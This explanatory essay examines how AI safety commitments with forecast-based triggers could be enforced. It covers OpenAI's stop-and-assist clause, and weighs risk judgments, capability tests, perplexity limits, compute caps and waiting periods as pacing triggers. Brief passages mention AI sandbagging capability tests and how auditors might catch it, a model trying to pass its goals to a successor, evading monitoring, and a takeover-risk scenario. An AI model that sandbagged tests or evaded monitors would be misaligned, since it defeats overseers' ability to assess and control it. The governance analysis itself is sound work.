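# Making AI safety commitments enforceable when their triggers are disputed forecasts

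## What a forecast-triggered commitment is and why it is hard to enforce

An AI safety commitment is a published promise, usually from a company or a government, to act or hold back if a stated condition is met. The condition can be a plain fact, such as the release of a product, or a forecast trigger, which is a probability judgment such as that a model could probably help someone build a weapon or that a competitor will probably have a far more advanced system within two years. Commitments with forecast triggers are hard to enforce because the people whose forecast decides whether the condition is met would often lose money or standing if the promise took effect, and an outsider who disagrees with their estimate has a hard time showing that it is wrong.

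An early example is the passage in OpenAI's 2018 Charter usually called the stop-and-assist clause. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI wrote that it feared a late race to AGI with no time for safety precautions. So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

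The Charter does not specify whose probability estimate counts. It could be that of OpenAI's management, its safety staff, the rival's own engineers or a panel of outsiders. "Success" presumably means building AGI, though a strict reader might require that the AGI also be safe, and people can argue at length about what counts as "most economically valuable work". If OpenAI and a rival each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, it is unclear whether the rival would be close to AGI "before" OpenAI. Nobody outside the company has the authority to decide these points. The required response is also unclear, since "stop competing" could mean ending a training run, withdrawing products or lending out staff and chips, and the rival would have to want the help.

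### What became of the clause

In March 2026, someone argued publicly that the clause's condition had already been met. Any such argument needs to establish that some competitor has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years and that this competitor is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". OpenAI can reject either premise without saying anything demonstrably false, which is a weakness in the clause whether or not the argument is right.

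A month later, OpenAI's chief executive published a new list of five principles that does not include stop-and-assist. In the closest passage of *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. He gives no probability there, does not mention a rival in the lead and does not promise to stop competing. Elsewhere in the post he promises to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he does not mention the stop-and-assist clause. The clause was still on OpenAI's Charter page in mid-August 2026.

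The legal standing of OpenAI's Charter is unclear. Until 2025, the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit arm put the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit, according to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*. In October 2025 OpenAI turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions. California's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the corporation to publish the Charter, sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco and allows termination only if both sides consent. Delaware's condition goes a little further. According to Delaware News (2025), the state's news service, the corporation must use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission.

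Based on these agreements, the podcast 80,000 Hours, in its episode *OpenAI*, described the clause as still binding. Its guest, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, had co-written a more guarded assessment. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign critical of the change, welcomed the Charter's survival but held that the clause would legally bind the corporation only if the certificate of incorporation contained it, which it does not. The guarded reading is probably right. A judge can easily find out whether OpenAI publishes its Charter, but would have much more trouble deciding whether a rival's chances have passed one half. In September 2026, eight years after the Charter was published, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual mission report that it still holds to the clause, and to describe how it has prepared to carry it out.

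### The parts of a commitment

A commitment of this type has six parts, and the Charter clause fills in about half of them.

| Part | What it settles | In the Charter clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that brings the promised action into force | A suitable rival comes close to AGI first |
| Threshold | The level at which the trigger counts as met | Above 50% within two years, offered as a typical case |
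| Adjudicator | The person or body whose finding settles whether the trigger is met | None |
| Consequence | The promised action | Stop competing and start assisting, on terms to be agreed |
| Default | What happens if nobody decides, or the deciders cannot agree | None stated, so OpenAI carries on |
| Release condition | What ends the promised action once it has begun | None |

The last two rows, the default and the release condition, are easy to overlook. With no stated default, the company that made the promise can go on competing for as long as nobody reaches a finding. A drafter who wanted a stronger commitment could reverse this and require the company to stop unless someone finds that the threshold has not been reached. The missing release condition becomes a problem once the company has stopped. If OpenAI stopped and two years passed without AGI, it would be unclear whether it owed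 another two years of help or was free to compete again. A company that sees no way out of a promise will be slower to admit that the promise has come due.

AI companies' current safety policies commit them to having specified safeguards in place if a model gains a specified dangerous ability, and to delaying if those safeguards are missing. Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, popularized the name "if-then commitments" for these policies in 2024. Most of them start from test results rather than dates, but concluding from a test result that a model could really help someone cause a disaster still takes a judgment of probability.

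### One outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong

A company might commit to stop competing if the chance that a rival builds AGI within two years is above 50%. If one honest forecaster puts that chance at 35% and another puts it at 60%, whether the company stops depends on which forecast it uses.

If one forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving within two years and another gives it 35%, the outcome will be only weak evidence about which number was right. If AGI arrives, an observer who started with no opinion between the two should be about 63% confident in the 60% forecast, because it gave the event 1.7 times the probability that the other did (0.60 divided by 0.35). If AGI does not arrive, the same calculation (0.65 divided by 0.40) leaves the observer about 62% confident in the 35% forecast. Neither result comes close to showing that either forecaster was mistaken, let alone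 dishonest. To reach odds of 20 to 1 between the two, the observer would need on average 23 or 24 independent forecasts with the same gap, which would take nearly half a century if each covered two years and they ran one after another.

Deliberate shading is even harder to catch. If a forecaster believes the probability is 60% but reports 49%, the report puts the company below the threshold, and it would take about 120 such forecasts to reach the same 20 to 1 odds that the reported figures were off. The outcome also comes too late to help, because the company had to decide two years earlier. The promised action may also change the outcome. If OpenAI joined forces with a rival, the rival's chances would go up. If a company adds safeguards because harm looks likely, and no harm follows, the original warning can look like a false alarm.

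A gap of 25 percentage points is realistic. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports on surveys that asked mostly the same questions of American adults and the staff of Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. It found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff also think that by 2030 AI could handle four fifths or more of what they do now, while only 5% of American workers think so about their own jobs. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), says the surveys polled 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026, and adds that the two groups have similar views of AI's present abilities. The disagreement is therefore mostly about future abilities, and more tests of today's models might not do much to settle it.

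Specialists who do not work for one company forecast differently. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If so, the median expert's middle estimate was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80% and put the middle year at 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, far short of a better-than-even chance within two years.

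Anthropic's staff and the experts answered different questions, so the gap between 2030 and 2050 does not show that they disagree by twenty years. A single Nobel-level discovery is a much lower bar than the panel's AGI, which has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The 91% is also the share of staff who expect such a discovery, not the probability they assign to it. A person could hold both views at once. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a third milestone, an AI so good at programming that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give it up. A carelessly worded trigger could count any of these milestones as "success".

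Experts disagree even when they answer carefully. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers. In the spring 2026 survey, 53% of the experts who had also answered in 2025 thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely match that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The other 47% favored some higher or lower level. The experts' estimates also go out of date quickly. In the same survey, they estimated how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI would be able to finish with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR put an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

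### What insiders know may not be verifiable

Some disputes about forecasts would shrink if everyone had the same evidence, but people rarely do. Economists who study contracts distinguish what the parties can observe from what they can verify, meaning prove to an outside party such as a court. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, Oliver Hart and John Moore (1988) analyzed a buyer and a seller who both learn what a good is worth and what it costs to make, but cannot prove either figure to a judge. A contract that tied the price to those figures would be no use to them. They have to write an incomplete contract, based on cruder facts that a judge can see, such as whether delivery took place, and renegotiate later.

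Forecast triggers are especially hard for outsiders to verify. A company's engineers may know that the latest training run went unexpectedly well, while outsiders see only what the company releases. Even with every document available, a court could not check a probability the way it checks a delivery note, because a probability is a belief. The Charter clause adds a further difficulty, because OpenAI has to judge the progress of a rival that keeps its own secrets. The company that makes the promise, the company that would benefit and any judge would all have different evidence.

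One response in this branch of economics is to specify who decides in situations the contract doesn't cover, rather than trying to describe every contingency. The California Attorney General secured a similar arrangement with OpenAI. A committee of the company's nonprofit parent can halt the release of a model even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. Nobody has to prove a probability first, but the arrangement depends on the committee's information and its willingness to act.

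### A wise promise can be costly to keep

Even if the evidence were perfect and everyone agreed on the forecast, the company might still not want to do what it promised. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a plan can be the best one available when a government announces it but not when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call this time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it declares that it will never pay for flood defenses. But people can see that once houses are there, the government will prefer paying for defenses to letting the houses flood, so they build and the government pays.

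The stop-and-assist clause follows the same pattern. Its benefits come early, since a promise to step aside may make rivals less frantic and the public more trusting. The whole sacrifice comes later, when AGI looks close and a share in the company that builds it looks most valuable. Not For Private Gain put the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion in late 2025, and noted that the nonprofit would receive more shares if the company's value rose at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaigners worried that this would tilt the nonprofit toward speed, and with it the committee that can halt releases. Anthropic later dropped its own promise to pause. Central banks face the same difficulty when they announce future interest rates in advance (forward guidance).

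A company can back out of a commitment more easily when the trigger is a forecast than when it is a fixed date, because it doesn't have to break its word in public. If it promised to stop when a forecast probability reaches 50%, it only has to find reasons for thinking the figure is 45%. Honest experts disagree so much that such reasons will be easy to find, and the company's managers may even believe them.

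### Rules and standards

The legal distinction between rules and standards helps in deciding how much of a commitment to fix in advance. *Rules versus Standards* (Louis Kaplow, 1992) illustrates it with speeding. A law against driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, because the lawmaker decides in advance what is allowed and the court only has to find out how fast the car was going. A law against driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because the court decides after the event what counts as excessive. Rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply. Kaplow concluded that rules tend to be worth the effort when the same situation comes up often, since the drafting is done once and saves work each time the rule is applied.

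By that reasoning, a one-off event like a rival nearing AGI calls for a standard. But a standard needs a judge whom both sides will accept, and the Charter clause has none. Someone has to judge whether there is a "better-than-even chance", because no instrument measures that probability the way a speedometer measures speed. The clause therefore works as a standard, even though it contains a numerical threshold.

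A drafter can bring a forecast trigger closer to a real rule by specifying in advance how the triggering number will be produced. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did this for its question on AGI, which counts AGI as having arrived when more than half the panelists agree that it exists. A court could check whether a majority had agreed, even if it could not check whether the majority was right. The parties would then argue at an earlier stage, over who sits on the panel and exactly what question it must answer.

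## Choosing what the trigger measures

A commitment's trigger can be a panel's majority vote, a judgment of overall risk, a numerical forecast, a test result, a statistic from training, the amount of computing power in use or a date. People argue most about risk judgments and least about dates, but a date is only weakly related to danger. Most of these triggers are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of the risk itself, and a company can sometimes change a proxy without reducing the risk.

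AI companies argued publicly about this choice in late 2026. That summer, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter about "pacing the frontier", which means controlling how fast the most capable AI advances. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Slowing down requires deciding what to measure, and by early December Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the forecasting group AI Futures Project had all given different answers.

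### A judgment of overall risk

A company could promise to stop if its AI becomes too dangerous. To judge whether the AI is too dangerous, the company might write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In what the AI Futures Project calls safety-case-based pacing, outside auditors read the safety case before the company deploys a model. If they find it unconvincing, the company halts development until it has addressed their concerns.

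Auditors could also estimate the risk as a number. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, proposed that several outside groups estimate the risk from everything a company does over a coming period, with a weighted average of their estimates deciding the matter. In their example, getting from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task takes 1.5 years at full speed, with a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. They suppose that regulation could bring this down to 40%, and put the permitted risk at roughly 1% a month for each of three leading companies. (Spreading 40% evenly over three companies and 18 months gives about 0.95%.)

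Lifland and colleagues thought this would be the ideal form of regulation if done well, because it rewards whatever lowers the risk. A company that catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor should withdraw the model and fix the problem. It should also choose a safer design even if it needs ten times the computing power. A limit on computing power gives the company no reason to do either.

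In November, though, their colleague Westover (2026) argued in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under great pressure to let development continue. A company might then continue dangerous development with the auditors' approval. Regulators could also favor one company over another, and this would be hard to prove.

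Westover's other main objection is about timing. A driver heading toward a cliff should brake well before the edge, even if they know exactly where it is, because the brakes may be weaker than they thought. A company that waits until a model is too dangerous to deploy may already have developed methods that a thief could use to build the same model. As in the flood-plain problem, other companies and countries also have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now is costly and visible.

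The objections about theft and late braking apply mainly to safety cases that cover only deployment. Lifland and colleagues wanted assessors to examine the company's whole operation, which would include its security. The lack of a method is harder to overcome. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up one company's research, a much narrower question than whether AI will cause a catastrophe. METR had extensive access but still found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

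### A numerical forecast

A forecast trigger can be based on something more specific than overall risk, such as the chance that AI can do a certain job by a certain date. The forecast can come from a panel of people or from a formula. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting how AI agents will score on tests. Some predict the score directly from computing power or release date, while others first predict a general measure of ability and then work out the score from that. The researchers backtested the methods, using past data to check how well they would have predicted results that were already known.

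A company that commits to a formula in advance has less room to bias the result later, and an outsider with the same data can redo the calculation. But the company can still influence the outcome through its choice of formula or by withholding its newest results. The forecast is also no more relevant than what it predicts, so even an excellent forecast of a test score has little relevance if the test has little to do with building a weapon.

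### A tested capability

The if-then commitments in AI companies' safety policies mostly depend on tests for a dangerous ability, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices work through a simulation of an attack's core steps, with and without help from the model. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. An outsider can check those rates more easily than what they imply about a real attack.

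Amodei wants the law to use triggers like this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that AI can be built safely. A capability trigger suits that position because it holds back only models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. Amodei would let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk, using a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) agreed that the government should have this power but doubted that any process could avoid contested judgments.

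A company could game a capability test by training its AI to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Lifland and colleagues thought auditors could probably catch this. The auditors could train the AI further on the tested tasks to see whether a hidden ability appears, and have AI auditors search the company's research for signs of sandbagging. Keeping some test questions private would also help.

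A company that avoids looking for bad behavior may be harder to deal with. Westover points out that if bad behavior in a test can lead to a ban, companies have less reason to run tests in which a model might behave badly, such as realistic hacking exercises. A drafter can partly prevent this by specifying which tests the company must run and how often.

### Perplexity as a limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a measurement that companies can take much earlier. Companies first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, to teach it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Perplexity measures how well the pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen before.

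To calculate it, take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The pretraining loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. If a model gives every correct token a 25% chance, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

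OpenAI measures this on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses (also called log-perplexities) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It also reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The steps look small, and if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at 0.76, and would reach about 50% between 0.70 and 0.68.

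The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has recently started to fall much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate, but takes less than five months at the new one. Someone who wrote a forecast trigger in 2025 by extending the existing trend would have been badly wrong within a year.

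Pachocki proposed that developers commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Reaching a limit would trigger a stop, and the release condition would be a concrete milestone in people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. Pachocki did not say who would judge whether the milestone had been reached. That judgment is likely to be at least as contentious as judging risk, but developers would already have stopped at the limit while they argued about it.

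Perplexity has practical advantages. A company can measure it before a model is finished, and the result is a single number. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Pachocki also acknowledged four difficulties, which the AI Futures Project later listed. Companies' figures are hard to compare, perplexity is only loosely related to tests that could guide decisions, it misses progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

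### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he had three objections to using it as a limit.

He objected first that loss does not register anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. To show how much this matters, he compared loss with Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates the figures:

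| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. If the companies had agreed on a loss limit of 0.89, OpenAI could have built o3 but would have had to hold back GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

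Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity despite being almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 at a perplexity a little below GPT-4's would not have restricted most of OpenAI's progress over that period.

The effect of a perplexity limit would depend on how much companies can improve their models without lowering perplexity. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated this using 19 downloadable reasoning models. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a public ability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best such models overall, a ratio of 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a perplexity cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer exactly,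 especially once companies under a cap put all their effort into other methods. Kaplan's objection therefore means that a perplexity limit would be incomplete, but halving the speed of progress would still be a large change.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make their loss look worse while keeping the model just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice something that crude, but they would have more trouble with a company that had an honest technical reason for changing how it splits text into tokens or for training its model to predict several tokens at once.

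The choice of test text also matters. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the sudden acceleration in OpenAI's curve may be a measurement artifact, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text. Ivanov found that measuring perplexity on code, web pages or a mixture made little difference to the 52% result, which makes the choice of code less worrying. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a common test set for all the companies.

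His last objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that acts against people's intentions. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models earn rewards, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. If he is right, a company could obey the limit and build a more dangerous model than it would have without the limit.

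Larsen and colleagues still favored a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party enforced it. They expected auditors to notice the worst gaming and the companies to amend the standard over time. They worried more about what they call overhang. Researchers could keep discovering better training methods during the pause without using them, so progress would jump once the limit was relaxed or someone broke it. Thieves could also steal the unused methods.

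Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the danger than perplexity is, but harder for an outsider to check. Anthropic had already tried to measure AI's share of its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company collected about 15,000 research tasks from its work records and sorted them into 542 groups. Claude, Anthropic's AI, investigated how people and AI carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The company concluded that Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

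A trigger based on that index would depend on the company's records, its choice of tasks and its own AI's ratings. Outside experts can examine all of these, but they may not be able to share what they learn. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the same question. The public would then have to trust METR's judgment about whether the threshold had been reached.

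### Limits on computing power

The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the computing power that companies put into making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In the paper's sample disclosure, 64% of a company's computing power goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. The paper suggests capping capabilities research at 15%, which would cut that company's computing power for such research by more than three quarters. The computing power freed up could go to serving customers or safety work.

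An auditor can count chip-hours without deciding whether AI is dangerous. Lifland and colleagues add that if a limit applies equally to every leading company, a government can't easily use it to punish one it dislikes. Officials could still take a bribe to ignore a violation, but this would be easier to prove than bias in a judgment about risk.

Classifying computing jobs as safety or capabilities research is harder than counting them. An experiment that makes a model more reliable might make it both safer and more useful, and a company under a cap would like to call it safety research. Larsen and Dean would count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, but they admit there are many edge cases. Lifland and colleagues proposed making companies publish the code and results from their safety computing. A company that used that computing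 for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

Caps can also miss dangerous models because better software lets companies reach the same ability with less training, as noted by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A rule that applied only to larger training runs would have missed them. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource in AI research.

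A cap on research computing is less vulnerable to this than a cap on single training runs, because companies need computing power for the experiments that lead to more efficient methods. Larsen and Dean count those experiments toward the 15%. But a percentage cap allows more research computing as a company buys chips. If the total computing power of the company in their example grew to a little over four times its current size, 15% of the new total would equal the old research allocation. Westover suggests a limit based on how much companies were using at the end of 2026, which would avoid this.

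The opposite problem is that a cap may slow companies down while the risk is still low. Lifland and colleagues found that when research computing is held to a constant percentage, most of the delay comes at relatively low levels of AI ability. They would rather have the delay later, when progress is more dangerous and more capable AI could help with safety research, so they recommend tightening the cap as abilities increase. The company and the auditor would then argue about capability tests again, but only over how tight the cap should be.

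### Waiting periods

A date is the simplest trigger to check. A company could promise not to start a training run before January, and anyone with access to its records could see whether it kept the promise. But a date is connected to danger only if the drafter happened to choose it well. A waiting period is more useful because it starts from an event that matters.

Amodei proposes that companies wait before using a significantly more capable new frontier model to improve future ones. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could increase it substantially. He wants to prevent AI from designing its successors in a rapid loop without human understanding. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

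The length of the wait is hard to dispute, but someone has to decide when it starts. A company could release a series of small updates and say that none of them is "significantly" more capable than the last. It could also dispute whether an AI helps improve a future model when it saves researchers time by fixing ordinary software bugs. These disputes are narrower than one about catastrophe, and an auditor with access to usage logs could settle many of them.

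Forecasters have modeled how much delay the proposals would produce. In the table, "research automation" means AI that matches the best human AI researchers.

| Measure | Main assumptions | Median or estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months to research automation, 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
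| 14-day wait | Continues throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | AI Futures Project's latest model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Same model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
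| 15% cap on research computing | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself | Larsen and Dean |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) explain that the delays are short because researchers keep using the best model already available to them, which is only slightly behind the newest one. By their calculation, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, or about a third of a year. They compare this with Amodei's earlier hope that pacing might buy "even an extra year or two".

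These estimates shouldn't carry too much weight. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. Lifland assumes that the wait would cover every small improvement, which he calls generous, and he describes the waiting-period results as medians of wide distributions. He also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The comparison between a research cap and a short wait is more informative than the exact number of days, but the cap is much stricter, so a fairer comparison would include the nine-month wait that Lifland and colleagues suggested in August.

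A waiting period, unlike a constant computing cap, restricts researchers more when AI is improving faster. A two-month wait matters little when progress is slow, because a model from two months ago is nearly as good as the newest one, but it puts researchers much further behind when progress is fast. Lifland and colleagues expected a fixed lag to slow progress less than a computing cap at low levels of AI ability and more at high levels. Someone who doubts that rapid self-improvement will happen can also accept the rule easily, since they would expect it to have little effect.

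### Relevance against verifiability

Much of this disagreement comes from different views on whether AI is already dangerous enough to slow down. Westover thinks recent security failures and incidents show that it is. On that view, the trigger only has to set a limit that companies can't argue their way around, whether or not it detects danger, and computing power and dates work well for this. Amodei wants development to continue wherever it is safe, so he needs a trigger that can distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

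A commitment can use more than one trigger. Companies could adopt a waiting period or an audited computing cap that applies regardless of what anyone believes about the risk, and use capability tests to tighten it. A company that successfully disputed the test results would still face the basic limit. Such a commitment will sometimes hold back a safe model, and it may miss a danger from a new method that needs few chips. But companies could start following it without first agreeing on how to measure the risk.

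The scores below are rough judgments based on the evidence above, and assume that an auditor can see the company's records.

| Trigger | Relevance to danger | Verifiability | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment of overall risk | High, if the assessors are competent | Low: experts can read the same evidence differently | Low: companies can press assessors, and bias is hard to prove |
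| Numerical forecast | Medium to high, depending on the question | Low for a personal estimate, medium for a fixed formula | Low to medium: companies can shade estimates or withhold data |
| Tested capability | Medium to high | Medium: others can repeat the test but may dispute what it implies | Medium: auditors can look for sandbagging, but companies may avoid revealing tests |
| Training statistic | Medium: it misses reinforcement learning | Medium to high with a shared test set | Low to medium: companies can worsen the number without weakening the model |
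| Computing power | Medium: it misses gains in efficiency | High for total use, medium for the share spent on capabilities | Medium: companies can mislabel research |
| Date or waiting period | Low for a date, medium for a wait after a new model | High for a date, medium to high for a wait | High for a date, medium for a wait, because companies can split a big improvement into small ones |

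## Setting the threshold, the burden of proof and the rule for combining forecasts

After choosing what to measure, a drafter has to set the threshold at which the commitment takes effect. The threshold should depend on how burdensome the required action is and how much harm it would prevent. A company that only has to add a filter to its chatbot can act on a small chance of disaster, while one that has to stop development for a year will want stronger grounds.

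### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability of a disaster if the company does nothing, L the loss the disaster would cause, e the share of that loss that acting would avert, and C the cost of acting. On average, acting saves p × e × L, so it is worth doing when

p × e × L > C

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the threshold, p*:

p* = C / (e × L)

Suppose delaying a model would cost $5 billion, the disaster would cost $1 trillion, and the delay would avert half the loss. Then the threshold p* is $5 billion / (0.5 × $1,000 billion), or 1%.

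A company that delays when the chance of disaster is exactly 1% will usually seem to have wasted its money, because no disaster was coming in 99 out of 100 such cases. The 100 delays together cost $500 billion, the same amount that delaying saves in the one case where a disaster was coming.

People who agree about p can still disagree about whether to act. If the delay costs $5 billion, the threshold varies with L and e as follows:

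| Loss (L) | Acting averts 10% | Acting averts 50% | Acting averts 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 50% | 10% | 5.6% |
| $1 trillion | 5% | 1% | 0.56% |
| $10 trillion | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.056% |

A company might argue that delaying its model is pointless because a competitor will release a similar one anyway, which is a claim about e. If the company persuades the adjudicator that e is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the threshold for a $1 trillion loss rises from 1% to 5%, even though nobody has changed their mind about the danger.

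L depends on whose losses count. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $100 billion has no financial reason to care about the other $900 billion, so its threshold is 10%, ten times society's. The gap is probably wider, because some of the sales a company loses by delaying go to its competitors, which costs society very little.

The formula is much less useful for human extinction. Some people would set L so high that a one-in-a-billion chance justified almost any expense, and nobody can forecast that precisely. Even for smaller disasters, it is better to write the final percentage into the commitment and publish the assumptions behind it separately. Otherwise the company can reopen the argument about L and e whenever p gets close to the threshold.

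### Forecasts of biological risk

Researchers have collected estimates of p, and indirectly of e, for human-caused epidemics. For the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then re-estimated it for thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained some ability, and for scenarios with added safeguards.

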